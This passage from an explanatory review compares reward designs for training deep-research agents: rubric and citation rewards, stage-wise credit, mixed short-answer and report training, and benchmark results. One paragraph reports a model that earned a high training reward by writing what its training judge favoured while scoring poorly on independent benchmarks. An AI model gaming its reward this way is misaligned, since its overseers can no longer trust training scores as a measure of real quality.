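A judge scores the agent's report and a reference report from 0 to 10 on each criterion. The program combines the scores using DeepResearch Bench's formula and converts the result into one of five reward levels.

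| Agent's share of the combined marks | Agent's mark relative to the reference's | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | At least equal | 1 |
| 0.475 to 0.5 | 90% to 100% | 0.75 |
| 0.45 to 0.475 | 82% to 90% | 0.5 |
| 0.425 to 0.45 | 74% to 82% | 0.25 |
| Below 0.425 | Below 74% | 0 |

The final reward also depends on citations. If s is the rubric reward and f is the share of checkable citations that support their claims, then

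R = 0.75 × s + 0.25 × s × f.

Suppose the heat pump report gets a mark of 6.6 and the reference gets 7.4. The agent's share is 6.6 / 14, or 0.471, so s is 0.5. Of the agent's 20 citations, 12 support their claims, 4 do not, and 4 link to pages that the checker cannot open. The program ignores the last 4, so f is 12 / 16, or 0.75. The reward is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.47.

The same report would earn 0.5 with perfect citations and 0.375 with none. A bad report earns a low reward even with good citations, because both terms contain s. Citations can still have a large influence under GRPO, because if all eight attempts at a request fall into the same reward level, only their citations separate them.

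The citation term measures the share of citations that are sound, not how many claims are cited, so a report whose only citation is sound gets full marks for f. DR Tulu's citation reward covers this case by having a judge decide whether each uncited claim needs a source.

### Scores that fail to separate reports

Two scoring methods failed before Xie and colleagues settled on this one. In the first, a judge marked each criterion as unmet, partly met or met, without seeing a reference report. About half of the responses scored close to 1, so the scores could not separate good reports from mediocre ones. The researchers suspect that a judge tends to be generous when it has nothing to compare a report with.

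They then had the judge compare each report with one by a stronger model and record a win, a tie or a loss. The agent was still weak and lost almost every time, so nearly all the scores were 0. Like questions that are far too easy or far too hard, both methods gave GRPO few score differences to learn from. Marking both reports on a fine scale solved the problem, because the agent could then earn credit for losing by less.

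DR Tulu's judge uses the same three levels as the first failed method, but the paper does not report the same inflation. This may be because many of the criteria come from comparing attempts, and the program deletes added criteria that don't distinguish between attempts.

Vague criteria are another problem. Shao and colleagues trained three versions of an early imitation model for 500 steps on scientific requests, each with a different kind of fixed criteria. In one version, the judge applied the same general instructions about comprehensiveness, thoroughness, factual accuracy and coherence to every report.

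| Criteria used as the reward | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| The same for every request | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Written from memory for each request | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Written after a search for each request | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

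The general criteria improved only the SQAv2 score and lowered the other three. Outside SQAv2, the criteria written after a search did no better than imitation, apart from a negligible gain on HealthBench. The SQAv2 gains may owe little to any of the criteria, because half of that benchmark's score concerns citations and a separate citation reward was active during these short runs. The full DR Tulu run eventually improved on all four benchmarks, so a developer who stopped after 500 steps might wrongly conclude that rewarding reports doesn't work.

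### Slow grading and unreliable rewards

Comparing two names takes a moment, but grading one attempt with a rubric tree took Xie and colleagues about 4 minutes on average and up to 30. At 4 minutes each, the 54,000 attempts in Zhang and colleagues' experiment would take 150 days to grade one at a time. QUEST's training program therefore grades many attempts at once and updates the model as soon as enough scores have arrived, without waiting for the slowest.

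DR Tulu's training was slow for a similar reason. More GPUs would not have sped it up, because outside services limited how many requests the program could send. Shao and colleagues switched off the citation reward after 650 steps, since it had stopped improving results and required many calls to a judge. At step 1,300, the average was slightly higher without the reward (61.2) than with it (60.6). But citation quality later fell, so they switched the reward back on for the last 650 steps. This suggests that an agent can lose a learned skill when the reward no longer covers it.

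The choice of judge also affects the reward. Xie and colleagues had two models judge the same three reports on each of 45 tasks. The judges ranked all three identically on 28 tasks and agreed on the better report in 113 of 135 pairs (84%). Most disagreements involved reports with similar scores. But GRPO learns from differences in score between the same agent's attempts at the same request, and those scores will often be similar.

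A high reward during training does not guarantee good reports either. When Shao and colleagues started reinforcement learning from Qwen3-8B without imitation, the model earned a higher training reward than the version that had learned by imitation first, but it scored much lower on the report benchmarks. One possible reason is that the training judge, GPT-4.1-mini, favored different reports from the benchmarks' judges, and the model learned to write what the training judge scored highly. The training rubrics may also have missed things that the benchmarks test. Within a single run, though, higher rewards usually went with better test scores.

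This is less of a problem with a correct-answer reward, because short-answer benchmarks measure the same thing as the reward. A developer who rewards reports needs to keep testing them with other judges, which adds to the cost.

### Scoring each stage of the work

DR Tulu and QUEST give a whole attempt one score, so a good plan gets a negative advantage if the agent writes a bad final answer. *RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing each attempt into four stages: planning, research, review and the final answer. The agent writes its own list of criteria while planning and uses it to decide what to look for. A judge then compares several attempts at the same request, writes separate criteria for each stage, and gives each stage a score from 0 to 1.

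The credit for a stage combines its own score with those of the later stages:

Gₖ = Rₖ + Σ λₖⱼRⱼ, summed over the stages j after stage k,

where Rₖ is the score of stage k and λₖⱼ sets how much credit it gets for stage j. The program compares this total with the totals for the same stage in the other attempts, and every word the agent wrote in that stage gets the resulting advantage.

Suppose every λ is 0.5 and there are two attempts at the heat pump report.

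| Attempt | Plan | Research | Review | Answer | Credit for the plan | Credit for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.55 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.30 | 0.7 |

Training would reinforce the plan from attempt A and the answer from attempt B. A reward for the final report alone would reinforce everything in B, including its poor plan.

The agent also learns to write short lessons from its finished attempts. A judge scores how useful each lesson would be, training reinforces the useful ones, and the best go into a memory that the agent can consult in later attempts.

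Li and colleagues tested both ideas by training four versions of the same imitation model for 600 steps, with DR Tulu's kind of reward as the baseline. Scoring each stage raised the average, as did training on lessons, and the version with both did best. This is good evidence that the additions help, although the researchers trained each version only once and tested it on only 100 questions per benchmark.

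There is weaker evidence that the finished agent, RubricEM-8B, is better than DR Tulu. RubricEM-8B averaged 55.5 on four report benchmarks after 1,400 steps, and DR Tulu averaged 53.6 after 1,900. But RubricEM-8B was already 3.2 points ahead after imitation, in which it learned from a different teacher model than DR Tulu did. Reinforcement learning then added 6.3 points to RubricEM-8B's average and 7.6 to DR Tulu's. On the three of these benchmarks that Shao and colleagues also used, the final 4,000-step version of DR Tulu averaged 58.0, slightly more than RubricEM-8B's 57.2.

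RubricEM makes grading cheaper because one call to the judge scores all four stages of an attempt, whereas DR Tulu's program makes a separate call for each criterion. Li and colleagues estimate that their judging costs were 60% to 70% lower.

### Transfer from reports to short answers

Training a model to write reports may also improve its short answers. Reinforcement learning for DR Tulu and RubricEM-8B used only long-form requests, and both teams tested its effect on short-answer questions.

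| Benchmark | DR Tulu, imitation only | DR Tulu, after report training | RubricEM-8B, imitation only | RubricEM-8B, after report training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 75.5 | 75.9 | 92.1 | 92.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 66.5 | 68.9 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| WebWalkerQA | 31.9 | 39.0 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| DeepSearchQA | – | – | 37.0 | 53.0 |
| Average | 58.0 | 61.3 | 67.8 | 73.5 |

DR Tulu's average rose by 3.3 points, and about 70% of that gain came from WebWalkerQA, which tests how well an agent navigates websites. RubricEM-8B improved most on DeepSearchQA, which tests comprehensive searching. Neither agent gained much on the simple factual questions in SimpleQA. This suggests that report training improved the agents' searching more than their ability to state an answer.

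The results do not show that an agent could learn to answer short questions from reports alone, because both agents had first been trained to imitate examples that included short answers. About 5,800 of DR Tulu's 16,000 imitation trajectories ended in short answers, including 1,438 from a training set related to WebWalkerQA, and RubricEM-8B's imitation data also included some. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened skills learned from these examples. Neither team trained a matching agent on short-answer questions for the same number of steps, so it is also unclear how much more that training would have helped.

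Transfer seems weaker on harder factual tasks. When Xie and colleagues ran DR Tulu on Mind2Web 2, it scored 1.6%, or about two of the 120 tasks. The benchmark measures how often an agent completes a whole task, so the score may not reflect partial progress. Nobody has published the imitation model's score on the same test, so it is unclear whether report training made DR Tulu worse.

QUEST's results were also mixed. Its reinforcement learning used 864 factual tasks and 269 reports. This training substantially improved the agent's reports but slightly lowered its scores on two short-answer benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and GAIA. Xie and colleagues suggest that these benchmarks require expert reasoning, which training for readable reports may weaken.

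### A controlled study outside web search

All these comparisons change the training requests and the reward together. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied them separately in *Where and What to Reward?*, though without web search. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no training as an assistant, on 5,000 prompts at a time. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many academic subjects, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier, which checks the final answer against a stored one, or from a reward model trained on human preferences, which scores the whole response.

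The table gives accuracy on mathematics problems (MATH500) and win rates on two tests of open-ended conversation.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Academic questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Academic questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
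| Chat requests | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat requests transferred to mathematics better than the reverse. The model trained on chat requests did almost as well at mathematics as the one trained on mathematics with a verifier, and its AlpacaEval 2 score was twice as high. Even an earlier model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many academic questions scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2.

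The gains depended on the training requests as well as the reward. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 for academic questions but only 4.4 for mathematics, where responses have less room to differ beyond the final answer. Switching from academic questions to chat requests added another 13.4 points. By analogy, a developer who trains on short-answer questions and also rewards explanations may get only part of the gain available from real report requests.

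The study also partly supports the case for short-answer training. Training with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3 to about 30 or 35, so rewarding only the final answer helped with open-ended requests. Much of that rise may have occurred because the base model was so poor at answering users. Deep research agents usually start from models that can already write long answers, so they may have less to gain.

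Yin and colleagues studied small models that wrote responses of at most 3,072 tokens without tools or citations. Their reward model was also trained on human preferences, which are close to what the conversation tests measure, and a rubric for research reports may not have that advantage. A chat model mostly phrases and organizes what it already knows, but a research agent must first find its material, so practice at searching could help reports more than practice at mathematics helps conversation. The study makes it more plausible that open-ended training transfers better than answer-checking, but it cannot show how large the difference would be for agents that search the web.

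## Combining short-answer training with report writing

Short-answer questions are easy to grade, and training on them clearly improves searching, so several teams keep them and teach report writing by other means. Some developers divide the work between two models, while others train one model on both kinds of task. The resulting agents write good reports, but few experiments show how much the short-answer training contributes to them.

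### One model to search and another to write

*Fathom-DeepResearch* (Singh, Singh and Moturi, 2025) uses two copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, one trained to search and the other to write. If the homeowner asked about heat pumps, the searcher would collect pages on prices, tariffs and radiators, and the writer would turn them into a report.

The searcher learned by reinforcement learning alone, without imitating a stronger model. It first trained on DuetQA, a set of 4,988 short-answer questions. Two OpenAI models with web search, o3 and o4-mini, wrote the questions. Each question included at least one fact from 2024 or later, so that a model could not answer from memory. GPT-4o made the wording vaguer. The researchers kept a question only if both searching models found the stored answer and GPT-4o failed without search.

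In the first stage of training, 90% of the reward depended on a correct answer and the rest on correct formatting. For a shorter second stage, the researchers added mathematics problems and older multi-step questions, and they changed the reward. A judge model now labels each search or page visit as new or redundant. For an attempt with correct formatting, the reward is

0.1 + max(1 − ρ, 0.5) if the answer is correct, and

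0.1 + 0.2 × min(1, S/8) + 0.2 × min(1, V/16) if it is wrong,

where ρ is the share of redundant tool calls, S is the number of new searches minus redundant ones, and V is the same difference for page visits. A correct attempt in which a quarter of the calls were redundant earns 0.85. A wrong attempt with S = 6 and V = 8 earns 0.35. A wrong answer can never earn more than 0.5.

This reward counts one cross-check of a fact on a second page as useful and further checks as redundant. An ordinary correct-answer reward gives no direct credit for cross-checking, although reports often need it.

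| Reward in the second stage | SimpleQA | FRAMES | WebWalkerQA | SEAL-0 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer and format | 88.2 | 58.2 | 43.2 | 21.6 | 5,500 tokens |
| With labels for each tool call | 90.0 | 64.8 | 50.0 | 22.5 | 14,500 tokens |

The new reward raised scores on all four short-answer benchmarks, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, giving credit to wrong answers lowered scores. The difference may be because Singh and colleagues' program stores the latest successful attempt at each question and adds it to the group when every new attempt fails. This makes a wrong answer less likely to rank first.

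### The hand-over from searcher to writer

When the searcher finishes, the writer receives the full record of the search. These records can exceed Qwen3-4B's usual context window of 40,960 tokens, so the researchers extended the writer's window to 65,536.

The writer first makes a private plan. It splits the request into sub-questions, which become the sections of the report, then assigns each piece of evidence to one or more sections and decides how to analyze it. Each section of the finished report may cite only the pages assigned to it, and the searcher must have explored all of them. For the heat pump report, the installer's and the consumer group's efficiency estimates might both go to a section on running costs, with a note to explain the difference.

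The writer learned all this by imitating GPT-5's plans and reports, and its training never included a reward for a good report. GPT-5 wrote these examples for 2,500 requests, which a program had generated from 100 real questions about law, business, technology, science and policy.

The table compares the system's DeepResearch Bench scores with those of two commercial agents and a 4-billion-parameter agent from Zhang and colleagues, who trained it only on short-answer questions with a citation-aware reward.

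| System | Overall | Comprehensiveness | Insight | Instruction following | Readability | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's deep research agent | 48.9 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 49.2 | 49.4 | 81.4% |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 47.0 | 46.9 | 45.3 | 49.3 | 47.1 | 78.0% |
| Fathom-DeepResearch | 45.5 | 43.0 | 45.1 | 48.3 | 46.1 | 56.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues' 4B agent | 37.5 | 33.9 | 30.0 | 45.7 | 43.8 | – |

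Fathom matched OpenAI's agent in insight and beat the 4B agent by 15 points, but it beat the 4B agent by only 2.3 points in readability. A small model can therefore write reports that score well for insight, even when its material comes from a searcher trained on short answers.

The citations are much weaker, with about 44% failing the benchmark's check. Limiting the writer to pages the searcher explored prevents invented URLs, but a cited page may still not support the sentence that cites it.

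Singh and colleagues did not test the searcher with an untrained writer or have the searcher write the reports itself, so we don't know how much the writer contributed to the result. Their separate writer would also be useful for following up on Zhang and colleagues' results, which need a test where one fixed model writes reports from different agents' searches.

Imitating GPT-5 does not always work this well. DR Tulu also learned from GPT-5's long answers, but it scored only 39.0 on DeepResearch Bench before rubric training raised its score to 45.4. One possible reason is that a model that only writes learns the task more easily than one that must also search. Another possible reason is that about two thirds of DR Tulu's long-form examples concerned scientific literature, while Fathom's requests covered a range of fields closer to the benchmark's.

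The writer also cannot send the searcher back for missing evidence, for example when no page gives the local electricity tariff. It may also overlook evidence already in the record. *Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces* (2026) argues that even after reinforcement learning, agents still omit evidence, combine documents poorly and make false statements about long texts. It proposes using an agent's own research attempts to train it to read long texts, which requires no extra labeling.

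### DR Tulu with only one kind of example

The most direct evidence on mixing long-form and short-form examples comes from an experiment by Shao and colleagues. They trained one version of the model to imitate DR Tulu's full mixture of examples, one to imitate only its 10,251 long-form examples, and one to imitate only its 5,801 short-form examples.

Removing the long-form examples substantially lowered scores on every report benchmark. Removing the short-form examples left report scores largely unchanged but noticeably lowered accuracy on short-answer tests such as 2WikiMultiHopQA. The researchers conclude that training on short-form examples alone does not reliably transfer to open-ended research.

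The number of examples does not explain this result. Training on just 5% of the full mixture, or about 800 examples, produced large gains on the report benchmarks. The version trained only on short-form examples used seven times as many and still did badly.

Report scores mostly leveled off once the model had trained on half of the mixture, while short-answer scores kept rising up to the full set. A developer with few good reports for the model to imitate may therefore lose little report quality, as long as the mixture includes some of them.

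This experiment tests imitation, so it is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning with a correct-answer reward. Training on an example trajectory that ends in one name directly teaches the model to write one name. A correct-answer reward does not penalize a long explanation, and Zhang and colleagues' agents wrote better reports after training with such a reward.

Most of DR Tulu's short-answer questions were also easy. The examples included 916 BrowseComp-style questions, which took an average of 8.6 tool calls, but the other short-form sources averaged between 2.3 and 3.7. Harder questions might have transferred better.

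Short-form examples still help an agent recognize when a user does not want a report. Shao and colleagues describe a case in which Ai2 ScholarQA, a program that always follows the same steps to write literature reviews, was asked to name two scientists in fewer than ten words. It named them, then added a second sentence about a researcher who had isolated a different species. DR Tulu, by contrast, can give either a short answer or a report.

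### Two kinds of task from the same facts

DR Tulu's long and short examples came from different collections, but *Search More, Think Less* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2026) generates both kinds of task from the same facts. Its program builds a graph from web pages, picks an entity, and collects the facts within a few links of it.

The program writes a short-answer question by starting with the facts farthest from the chosen entity and working inward, turning each layer into clues about the next until only that entity remains unnamed. A model checks each step, and the program rewrites the question if the answer is too easy to infer. For a research request, the program uses the same part of the graph but asks for an explanation or comparison that draws on all of it. The facts about Ilse Brandvold could produce both the question about her name and a request to explain how bridges replaced ferries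 between the world wars.

The team used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher for short-answer trajectories and GPT-5 for research trajectories, because GPT-5 was better at long-form synthesis. For short-answer questions, the team kept the shortest correct attempts. For research requests, it rejected shallow or incomplete attempts, then had a judge model assess the rest on DeepResearch Bench's four dimensions.

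The agent learned to imitate both sets of trajectories, then went through 60 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers but not report quality. It still scored 45.9 for its reports on DeepResearch Bench and 43.6% on BrowseComp. The team gives no report score from before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether that stage raised or lowered the score.

The benefit of mixed examples is hard to judge from the OPPO paper's comparison with Tongyi DeepResearch, because Tongyi's scores vary between papers. The OPPO paper lists Tongyi at 45.7 on DeepResearch Bench, a figure taken from another paper, which puts the OPPO agent only 0.2 points ahead. But Shao and colleagues measured 40.6 for Tongyi, and Xie and colleagues reported 40.5. Tongyi's insight scores differ even more, with 44.2 in the OPPO paper and 34.3 in Shao and colleagues' test.

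If the higher figures are right, an agent rewarded only for correct answers can write reports about as well as one trained on both kinds of task, and its apparent lack of insight is largely due to how researchers prompted or graded it. If the lower figures are right, the OPPO agent leads by about five points, though its mixed examples are only one possible reason.

In *S1-DeepResearch*, Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also use graphs to generate closed questions and open-ended tasks. They argue that most existing datasets teach agents to find information but give them little practice in combining evidence, planning or writing structured reports. Their 32-billion-parameter agent also learned to follow detailed instructions, work with files and use predefined skills, so its scores cannot isolate the effect of the report examples.

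### Research requests inferred from existing reports

*SearchArt* (Huawei Cloud's post-training team, 2026) starts from surveys, reviews and analytical reports that experts have already written, and uses a language model to infer the request that each one would answer. For example, a review of heat pump trials might yield a request to compare measured efficiency in old houses and explain why the results differ.

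The request must not reveal the document's title or authors, because an agent could then look it up. The publication date serves as a cutoff so that the agent and the reference document draw on the same knowledge. For English documents, the team favors peer-reviewed or highly cited papers. For Chinese documents, a language model judges the depth of analysis and the quality of the evidence.

The team also collected questions through a public web interface. One example is whether to replace two 27-inch monitors with one 32-inch monitor for programming, spreadsheets and occasional gaming. The answer depends on the user's desk, budget and habits. The team kept realistic questions that had received satisfactory answers and used them as models for generating more.

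However, an expert survey works poorly as a reference answer. The reward compares the agent's answer with the reference, first by fixed rules and then, if those are inconclusive, with a judge model. This method suits a name or a number much better than a survey. The team describes no rubric for rewarding reports. It also discards reference answers above a set length, giving 1,000 tokens as an example, so it is unclear how a full survey could serve as a reference during reinforcement learning.

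The agent, SearchArt-27B, is a 27-billion-parameter model trained from Qwen3.5-27B. Training raised its score from 44.7 to 52.6 on DeepResearch Bench and from 58.4 to 63.5 on BrowseComp-Plus. The team tested both models itself on these two benchmarks. The reported gain on BrowseComp, from 61.0 to 70.1, is less certain because the 61.0 figure comes from an outside report and may reflect a different setup.

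Some of the report score may come from the program that runs the agent. In a planning phase, the agent gathers evidence and builds an outline with citations, while the program stores the full pages separately. The program then clears the agent's context, and the agent writes each chapter using only that chapter's evidence before joining and editing the chapters. The paper does not make clear whether the untrained model used the same program. If it did not, the program could account for much of the gain, since a similar report mode added more than 20 points to WebThinker's average without training.

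StepFun, which also works backward from published reports, trains a single model on separate sets of data for planning, searching, verification and report writing. It uses short-answer questions mainly to teach searching. Because the sets are separate, a developer can add examples of a weak skill without rebuilding the rest of the data.

### Comparing the combined systems

The table brings together the systems that combine the two kinds of training, including QUEST, which uses rubrics for both factual tasks and reports.

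| System | Parameters | How the developers combined the two | BrowseComp | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom-DeepResearch | 4B + 4B | Separate searcher and writer | – | 45.5 |
| DR Tulu | 8B | Mixed examples, then rubric rewards for reports | – | 45.4 |
| QUEST-30B | 30B | Mixed tasks, with rubrics for both | 37.0 | 45.3 |
| Search More, Think Less | 30B | Mixed examples, then a correct-answer reward | 43.6 | 45.9 |
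| S1-DeepResearch | 32B | Mixed examples | 36.7 | 46.5 |
| SearchArt | 27B | Mixed tasks and a program for writing chapters | 70.1 | 52.6 |

The first five systems score within 1.2 points of one another on reports, although they differ greatly in size and in what their developers rewarded. The papers did not all use the same judge model or setup, so these small differences do not establish a ranking. SearchArt scores clearly higher, but it also starts from a newer and stronger base model.

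Fathom, DR Tulu and the OPPO agent all imitated reports by GPT-5. Having good reports to imitate may matter more than the choice of reward in the final stage, but DR Tulu gained 6.4 points from rubric training, so the reward can matter too.

Of these comparisons, only DR Tulu's imitation experiment isolates the effect of the short-answer examples, and in that experiment they contributed little to report writing. Neither the OPPO team nor the Huawei team trained the same model with one kind of task removed.

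### Search scores and report scores

*Search More, Think Less* also lists BrowseComp and DeepResearch Bench scores for 16 systems, including commercial ones. The correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.76, but it falls to about 0.5 without four older open agents that scored low on both tests.

Some systems are far from the pattern. OpenAI's deep research agent scored 51.5% on BrowseComp and Moonshot AI's Kimi-Researcher scored 26.9%, but their report scores were close, at 47.0 and 44.6. OAgents, a framework running on Claude 3.7, scored just 22.2% on BrowseComp but had the highest report score of the 16 systems, at 50.8. Stronger underlying models also tend to do better on both tests, so even a high correlation would not show that training an agent to search improves its reports.
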